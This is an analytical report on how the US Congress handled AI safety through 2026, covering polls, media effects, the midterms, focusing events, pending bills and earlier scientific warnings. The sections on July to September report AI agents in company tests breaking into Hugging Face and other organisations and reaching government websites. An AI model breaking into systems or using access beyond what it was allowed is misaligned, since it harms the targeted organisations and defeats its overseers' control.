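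However, the share of members' AI posts that used the ethics frame rose from almost none in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Public posting can't explain much of that rise. Experts and advocacy groups are plausible causes, and so is the *Times*, whose articles on AI increasingly dealt with ethics. Schiff had no separate data on experts or advocates, so he couldn't determine which it was. Some experts and advocates were probably among the people using the hashtag, in which case part of the "public" influence on Congress was theirs.

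Schiff acknowledges several limits of his study. An outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post, and his models leave out such events and elections. He had to use judgement in choosing frames and keywords, and the data cover only three years and include few congressional posts. He also warns against assuming that the results apply to other issues or countries. The most important limit is that the data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. People who posted about AI in 2017–19 were a self-selected minority interested in technology, and they may have had little in common with the voters who opposed data centres in 2026.

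Schiff's main result differs from that of *Who leads? Who follows?* (2019), in which Pablo Barberá and colleagues studied social media posts on 100 policy topics. According to Schiff, they found that the general public doesn't lead Congress's priorities, but more attentive groups, including supporters of a member's own party, have a modest influence. The two results may be compatible, since people who post about AI with a hashtag are an attentive group.

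If members of Congress mainly follow their own supporters, the figure of two-thirds who want more regulation is misleading. Among Democrats, 80 per cent think the government is doing too little, while Republicans are divided over the president's approach. In October, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. If members do follow their supporters, we would expect public concern to produce more activity among Democratic members, and among Republican members whose voters are less attached to the president.

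### When news coverage leads to hearings

A hearing takes much more effort than a social media post. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, examined whether news coverage leads to hearings, using 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They sorted both into topics and kept the 16 domestic ones. For each month, they compared a topic's share of all hearings with its average share of the front page over the previous three months.

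The study tested Jones and Baumgartner's idea of a threshold for attention by using "media storms" as strong signals. To count as a storm, coverage of a subject had to rise by at least 150 per cent in a week, take up at least a fifth of the front page and last at least a week. The study period had 61 domestic storms, including those over the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

When there had been no media storm in the previous three months, each extra percentage point in a subject's share of front-page coverage was associated with a 0.26-point increase in its share of congressional hearings. The increase was 0.39 points if one of those months had a storm and 0.52 if two did. So additional coverage was associated with a larger increase in hearings when the press was already covering the subject heavily.

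But the model also subtracts 2.4 points for each month with a storm, so a storm increases a topic's expected share of hearings only when the topic averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. At an average of 30 per cent, coverage with one storm adds about 9.4 points to that share, compared with 7.8 points for the same coverage without a storm. At 10 per cent, it adds 1.5 points with a storm and 2.6 without. A brief burst of stories about an AI accident might therefore lead to fewer hearings than the phrase "media storm" suggests.

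Walgrave and colleagues also included answers to Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country. If the share of people naming a topic rose by ten percentage points, its share of hearings the next month rose by an estimated third of a percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant. This counts against the idea that members respond to what voters find important, at least from one month to the next. Voters' priorities may still matter through elections, and the news coverage in the model may already reflect some of those priorities.

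The study has limits. Hearings also led to news coverage, although the effect of coverage on hearings appeared stronger. Walgrave and colleagues don't claim that newspapers have an independent effect, because coverage also passes on information about real events. Their model explains only about 5 per cent of the variation within a topic over time, so it omits most of what determines the hearing calendar. The study leaves out defence, foreign trade and international affairs, which many members now connect to AI. Fewer people also depend on newspapers in 2026 than did in 1996.

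An expert who issues a warning when there is little AI news can therefore expect a single story about it to have little effect. The same warning may have much more effect when the press is already covering AI heavily, as it was after the incidents of summer 2026. Advocacy groups can rarely create that much coverage, but they can have experts ready to comment when it happens.

### What the November 2026 exit polls measured

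The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 56 per cent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote (23 per cent) or a "major" factor in it (33 per cent). Only weeks earlier, 3 per cent in another NBC poll had named AI data centres as the most important issue.

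The two results can both be right, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. In CBS News exit polls (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. By comparison, 56 per cent is substantial but not exceptional.

The NBC exit poll also asked voters about the country's most important problem. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite* gives the early results as the economy (39 per cent), the state of democracy (32), immigration (14), health care (8), foreign policy (4) and climate (3). These add up to 100, so AI was apparently not an option, and the results do not show how many voters would have chosen it.

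Sources also differ on what the 56 per cent refers to. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, and Reason says it was about AI data centres. Lau and colleagues say it also covered AI itself, and conclude that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate on AI policy. If the question was only about data centres, that conclusion goes too far, since a person can object to a data centre because of its noise without having a view on AI.

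The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted only on data centres. Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), although Reason counted two defeats. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. These votes were probably held where opponents had already organised, so the results exaggerate opposition in the country as a whole. But 76 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

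It is much harder to say whether the issue decided any seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape important races. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to stop issuing permits for data centres but lost. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only".

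But CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy. Democrats whose advertisements concentrated on data centres also tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. That is plausible, but someone could offer the same explanation even if the issue had moved few votes.

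In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in TPM by the researchers who ran it, people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who disliked Trump may also have disliked the data centres he was promoting.

### Safety and the other reasons for concern

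The same researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, given by 28 per cent of respondents, followed by quality of life (15 per cent), distrust of AI and its industry (13 per cent) and utility bills (10 per cent). Reason's article, by contrast, describes higher electricity prices as voters' primary concern about data centres. People may mention bills less often when they have to think of the reason themselves, or they may count energy as an environmental concern. Concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

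Only the 13 per cent who distrust AI raise a concern close to AI safety, and their reasons may differ. One wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, but others may distrust the industry for its wealth or its treatment of workers. On these figures, perhaps one person in eight opposes data centres for a reason that a safety bill would address.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and once managed a Republican senator's campaign, had a strong incentive to present the vote as a demand for safety. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fears about "being replaced by AI, losing their jobs", rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs", but he didn't mention loss of control over AI. Data centres are one of the few visible parts of the AI industry, so they attract anger about several different things.

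Congress can respond to most of this anger without touching AI safety. A law that made technology companies pay for their own electricity, or one that restricted where they may build, would satisfy many of the people who called data centres crucial to their vote. Super PACs on both sides spent heavily to influence how voters saw AI, but they did not control which part of the subject voters cared about.

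There are some signs that safety will benefit anyway. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. It plans to help write bills and to investigate why AI systems malfunction or are compromised. But joining a caucus takes little effort, and the previous summer's incidents could explain its formation as well as the election could. Incoming Democratic leaders and outside groups also say their oversight plans include companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The same plans cover a scandal at Nvidia, chip exports and surveillance, so safety will have to compete for time.

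The election affected AI safety most clearly by changing who holds power. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the safety bill she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. With a Democratic majority from January, she needs fewer Republican votes in the House than she did in the summer. In the Senate, Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed.

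## The AI incidents and resignations of 2026

Advocates, companies and voters put fairly steady pressure on Congress, but its attention to AI safety in 2026 came in bursts, mostly just after an accident or a public warning from inside an AI company. Political scientists call such accidents and warnings focusing events. These events fairly clearly draw attention, but it is less clear that the attention leads to action unless somebody is ready to use it.

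### What counts as a focusing event

John Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could measure an event's effects. His definition, which he restates in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), covers events that are rare, cause harm or suggest harm to come, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because it takes time to see how much attention an event has drawn. He looked for effects over the following two years, so by his standard it is too early for a final judgement on the events of 2026.

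In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy area. The aftermath varied with the type of event and with how people working in that area were organised. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general.

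Birkland originally thought that a disaster makes its causes clearer, so that policymakers can learn from it, but by 2019 he doubted this. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 11 attacks, more than a year before the official inquiry into them began. The political right had wanted many of the Act's provisions for years. The American nuclear industry had lost its protected position in Washington by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people blame for its decline. Since the accident did no visible damage, the industry could present it as proof that its safety systems worked. Birkland concluded that focusing events "do not by themselves create new politics and policies".

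If he is right, the AI events of 2026 should have revived existing proposals more often than they produced new ones, and proposals with organised backers should have got furthest. We can check the first prediction fairly well, but the second is harder to check because members of Congress rarely say who helped them write a bill.

### Whether a resignation qualifies

Unlike an accident, a resignation hurts nobody, although it can suggest that harm is coming, and the person resigning can choose the date. Birkland leaves out events that people can plan to their own advantage, such as protest rallies. A resignation with a public statement is somewhere between a rally and an accident, while an appeal by a company head is closer to a rally.

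Both can count as symbols under Kingdon's looser definition. But he thought a symbol catches on when it expresses something people already sense, so it reinforces a trend and rarely starts one. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. On this view, a researcher who resigns in protest should have much more effect after a series of accidents than before them.

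Kingdon also noticed that events close together draw more attention than the same events years apart. All the transport specialists who mentioned air accidents to him did so in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within about a year. The AI events of 2026 may have had a similar effect. *During Disaster* (2021) tries to adapt the concept of a focusing event to long crises, which may suit that year better than a definition built around single disasters.

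### April: a model too capable to release

In April Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected customers because it appeared able to get past the cybersecurity of banks, government agencies and large companies. Many members brought up the announcement at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April, according to the news story *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits in time.

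Other members had different interests. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, marvelled at a panellist's automated factories and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. The experts also disagreed. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Organised advocates were also active. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security concerns. Federal documents had favoured this competitive framing since at least 2016.

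The roundtable's title was much broader than one model, and committees usually plan such sessions well ahead, so the announcement probably affected what members discussed more than whether they met. Eleven days later Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. The bill combined more than 20 earlier proposals, so hardly any of it can have been a response to Mythos. No committee had marked it up by late November.

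### July and August: the break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This fits Birkland's definition far better than the Mythos announcement does, since the event was rare and had a victim. But OpenAI knew before the public did. AI companies usually learn of an incident first and have some control over when and how others hear of it, unlike with a leaking tanker, which everyone can see.

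Two days after the disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The rules would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where a company offers it to others, it earned at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

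The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. That would be a strange gap in a bill written in response to the break-in, so the sponsors had probably done most of the drafting before they heard about it. They may also have written it in a hurry.

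The idea of a kill switch was older. California's vetoed SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored, would have required one. Broadband Breakfast doesn't mention any outside group behind the federal version. That is weak evidence that no group was involved, since lawmakers don't have to name the people who help them.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, on the same day as the kill-switch bill. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with lighter duties for smaller companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of the bill came from the long draft Obernolte and Trahan had released in June, so they had settled its main ideas before the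 break-in. The Secure AI Development Act, on tracking AI incidents, reached the Senate on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for anyone to have written it in response.

Anthropic then announced that its own test models had broken into other organisations on three occasions. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to immediately schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They wanted the executives to testify under oath and independent experts to appear as well. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) complained that Anthropic had failed to notice its incidents for months, called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine", and raised the threat to jobs.

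One signatory, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, had talked at the April roundtable about the use of AI in the war with Iran and about AI's energy consumption. By August she had signed a letter about AI systems escaping from tests. One member's change is weak evidence, but we would expect this kind of change if the incidents, and not only a general worry about AI, were drawing members to the subject.

The letter had no Republican signatures, and only Republican chairs could call House hearings. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the break-in, due by 1 October, according to LaCasse.

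### September: Coxon and the company heads

In the week of 7 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reported that one of his reasons was that AI developers themselves thought the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about their fears.

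By 10 September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Thune, as majority leader, decides what the Senate votes on, and Cruz chairs the committee with jurisdiction. If the account is accurate, one researcher's warning prompted two of the senators with the most influence over AI legislation to act, which is stronger evidence than anything from 2023 that expert warnings influence Congress.

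Coxon seems to have hastened the talks rather than started them. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the bill as still the most likely vehicle for action that year. Disagreements are unlikely to have re-emerged within days of the first conversation. The proposal was also quite detailed by then. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported the same day that it would give developers a "duty of care" to design products that avoid catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, and wanted to override some state laws.

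Companies and lobbyists were also involved. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a plan that included lobbying for mandatory national rules. One of Reuters' sources on the Senate proposal was a lobbyist taking part in the negotiations, whose client Reuters didn't name. Coxon worked for none of these interests when he spoke, but his warning reached senators who were already hearing from them.

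On Saturday 12 September, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight. Thune said he spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward", according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. In the cases Birkland studied, companies tried to keep a disaster from becoming a general argument about their industry. In 2026, some of the largest AI companies widened the argument themselves, while other industry leaders, particularly Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down the danger. Legislators could therefore find industry support for or against more oversight.

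Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders the following week to ask for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. According to Solender, they argued that the "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. In this case, the incidents gave the two senators a new argument for an existing proposal. They had introduced the bill in September 2025, almost a year before the break-ins, and its approach dated back to the framework they published after their 2023 hearings.

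Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, arranged a closed briefing for colleagues on 16 September. LaCasse lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Because a scientist, an advocate and an investigator were to address the same senators, nobody could have measured their separate effects. Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had been requesting for months.

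In late September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to access an Australian government website and had reached the websites of three US federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had failed to meet its safety standards. By then the House had left Washington until after the election.

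### Which proposals were ready

The table compares what existed before each event with what came of it.

| Proposal | Event it followed | What existed beforehand | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July break-in | A similar rule in California's SB 1047 | Went to a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | July break-in | Draft text from June | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on evaluating AI | Break-ins and September warnings | The whole bill | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
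| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Coxon's resignation | Probably some earlier talks | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | September warnings | Advocacy groups' demand for a ban | Sanders proposed it |

Every proposal had some history, as Birkland would predict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because members of Congress propose so many AI bills that almost any AI incident would resemble the subject of an older one. The mismatch between the kill-switch bill and the break-in is more informative, since it suggests that legislators applied an available solution, largely unchanged, to a new problem.

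Legislators also did most of the preparation we can trace. Obernolte, Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal had worked on AI for years and would count as policy entrepreneurs. Advocacy groups had promoted several of the ideas, such as audits and kill switches, and may have helped with the text. The September events therefore support the claim that an event needs a prepared solution, but provide much less evidence on whether organised advocates have to prepare it.

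The order of events also counts against giving advocates too much credit for the timing. Safety groups had been visiting congressional offices since 2023, yet the Mythos announcement in April led to little more than anxious discussion. The same groups were still visiting in September, with roughly the same resources, when the Senate's majority leader was negotiating a bill. Their advocacy barely changed between April and September, so it can't explain much of the difference. The break-ins and insider warnings during those months, and the approaching election, are better explanations.

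Advocates may have influenced what Congress did once it was paying attention, but some of their most visible work in September was directed at the White House. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

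The simplest obstacle was lack of time. Reuters reported on 11 September that the House would sit for only one week before the 3 November election and the Senate for three. On 14 September some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already signalled that the House would take no action on AI before the recess.

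Johnson had reasons besides a shortage of time. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and later that the country didn't need a moratorium because it would "lose the race to China". He largely deferred to the White House. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also said existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggested to Reuters that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. Without his support, a bill would have needed enough votes to override a veto.

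A president's support seems to matter a great deal when Congress needs to act quickly. The Associated Press compared the AI debate with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress and the White House acted quickly although different parties controlled them. In both cases the president wanted a law. But both crises were also visibly harming millions of people by the time Congress acted, whereas the AI break-ins had alarmed many more people than they had hurt. Even supporters of a law treated the summer's incidents as warnings rather than as a disaster. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". His colleague Brian Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

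The Senate negotiators also disagreed with each other. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee markup would have to wait until after the election.

On the Senate floor that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent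 judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also insisted that federal standards deal with the patchwork of state laws, which brought the unresolved fight over preemption into the safety talks.

Warner can't have expected the bill to pass this way. The request for unanimous consent, on a bill that didn't yet have a number, probably did more to put opponents on record than to advance the bill. It also showed that the dispute had narrowed. Nobody in the exchange denied that advanced AI was dangerous. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety, and he and Warner were arguing about who should decide whether a model is safe.

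While Cruz was objecting, Johnson and several cabinet members were having lunch at the White House with the heads of the AI companies. The resulting accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Asked what legislation he wanted, Johnson talked about the companies' principles instead and promised that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied that they were "outstanding people".

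Schatz doubted that companies preparing for some of the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves voluntarily. But the accord gave reluctant members of Congress something to cite as a reason to wait when the incidents were freshest. OpenAI's cancelled release may have had a similar effect. Altman said the company was "pacing our progress", and members who wanted to wait could treat the cancellation as a sign that the companies' own checks worked, much as the nuclear industry had treated Three Mile Island.

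Congress responded quickly to a different AI event that autumn. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, members were circulating revised versions of several existing bills on chip exports to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which also hadn't become law by early December. Existing text was available in both cases, but the chip bills also had the Speaker's support and could be added to a large bill, and members who disagreed about AI safety shared a concern about China.

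### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress returned after the election for its lame-duck session and had passed no law on AI safety by early December. The most tangible progress on AI concerned household energy costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

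Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before the session ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so from January he will have more influence over the agenda than he had when he introduced the kill-switch bill. Trahan published an outline of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but a week later she had not published the text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

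The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting, and kill switches. Members had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not said what he thought of a joint committee.

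Organised groups are preparing more visibly for the new Congress than they did for the summer. In the first week of December, Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all development of the most advanced AI, started a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan that would require incident reports and let the government stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had started passing laws.

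The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs with two Democrats, also plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services. Congress had no such group in July but may have one when the next incident happens.

Bills that this Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the committees and the floor of both chambers. To override a veto, they would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

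## Earlier scientific warnings that Congress took up or left alone

Congress has paid serious attention to AI safety for less than four years, too short a time to know whether the hearings will lead to a law. Earlier warnings from climate scientists, astronomers and geneticists have longer records. Each group told Congress about a danger that most voters hadn't noticed, and the groups met very different amounts of organised support and opposition.

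### Climate change: attention before opposition

Congress held only two hearings on climate change between 1969 and 1984, then three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989. From 1990 to 2006 it held about eight a year. These counts, from *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making* (Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), are based on a search of hearing records for "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas".

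The most famous warning came during that rise. On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was a real trend, not a chance fluctuation. Senator Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat who helped arrange the hearing, later said he had picked the date because it was usually among the hottest of the year. Hansen's testimony probably contributed to the 21 hearings of 1989, as did Wirth's efforts and the weather, but the number of hearings had started to rise a year before Hansen spoke.

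In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) tested how attention responded to two indicators of the problem (atmospheric carbon dioxide and an index of extreme weather in the United States), high-profile international events and climate scientists' findings. They used vector autoregression, which Schiff later used on posts about AI. They found that all these factors generally increased attention, though the effects could differ between the news media and Congress.

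This is some of the better evidence that scientific information itself attracts attention. But the factors they name don't include advocacy groups, so if environmental organisations publicised a finding and Congress responded, the credit would go to the finding. Carbon dioxide levels also rise almost every year, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily over those decades.

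Voters' priorities don't explain the hearings well. Dunwoody's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* summarises a study by Craig Trumbo, which found that only 40 per cent of the public had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1987. That share reached 86 per cent within a few years, but in November 1989 only 12 per cent called global warming the most important environmental problem. News coverage and public concern peaked in 1989–90 and fell until at least 1992, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts, but Congress kept holding hearings.

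Scientists gave 558 of the 955 testimonies that Vedlitz and colleagues collected from congressional climate hearings for 1969–2006. Academics gave 22 per cent, compared with an average of under 4 per cent that Dye found across all subjects. Among scientists who took a clear position, 83 per cent said that warming was under way. About three-quarters of all witnesses wanted Congress to reduce climate change or adapt to it, and only 7 per cent wanted it to do nothing or opposed existing measures.

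Testimony to Congress favoured action on climate change, but Congress did not limit emissions in the 1990s. Instead, it passed the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which coordinates federal research and requires a national assessment every four years. Vedlitz and colleagues counted witnesses who mainly requested more research as wanting action, so the act was closer to what witnesses asked for than it seems.

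Organised opposition came after Congress had begun paying attention to climate change. In 1989, the year of the 21 hearings, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science and lobbied against limits on emissions for more than a decade. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Public concern was falling when Congress took up the legislation, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change*.

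By then the issue also divided the parties. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, is named after the weekly climate speeches of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat. He could give a speech every week without persuading anyone in the other party, so floor speeches are another form of attention that can grow while legislation stalls. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony, and cut many of them back in 2025.

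### Asteroids: a few astronomers and a committee staffer

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years and could threaten civilisation. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) describes how Chapman and other scientists worked out the essentials of this hazard at a workshop in 1981. They never published their report because the chairman was too busy to finish it, and Congress heard almost nothing about the subject for eight years.

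In 1989 Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison published a popular book on cosmic catastrophes, and NASA exaggerated how close an asteroid had come to the Earth. That June, Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, including Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, a California Democrat and later chairman of the House science committee. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, then lobbied for a better asteroid search. At Brown's request, Dawson added text to a 1990 NASA bill directing the agency to hold workshops on finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids.

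No industry stood to lose from an asteroid search, and the resistance came from NASA. The detection workshop proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, was prominent at the deflection workshop, where the organisers kept reporters out. Newspapers suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Chapman also blames a "giggle factor", and says that NASA's head of space science thought the search competed with research he preferred. The agency reportedly had $1.5 million for the work in 1992, but allocated less than $500,000 in 1993.

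Brown admitted the political difficulty at a hearing in March 1993. "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid", he said (reprinted in Morrison 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*). Sixteen months later, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. While they were still falling, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids, and Brown's committee wrote a ten-year deadline into the House's NASA bill. NASA delivered a plan in August 1995 but recommended against carrying it out, citing its budget. By then Republicans controlled the House, Brown was no longer chairman and Dawson had left. The committee held no hearing on the plan.

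Chapman says there was no partisan disagreement, so losing two interested people seems to have mattered more than the change of party. He is a participant who calls his own book chapter "a critical influence", but this part of his account doesn't flatter him.

In March 1998 an astronomer mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. The correction came a day later, but a House subcommittee hastily arranged a hearing for May, where members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA had recently adopted a goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and now promised to spend more on it. Chapman also testified, telling members that people "can still sleep well at night" (*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, 1998), a much milder warning than Hansen's.

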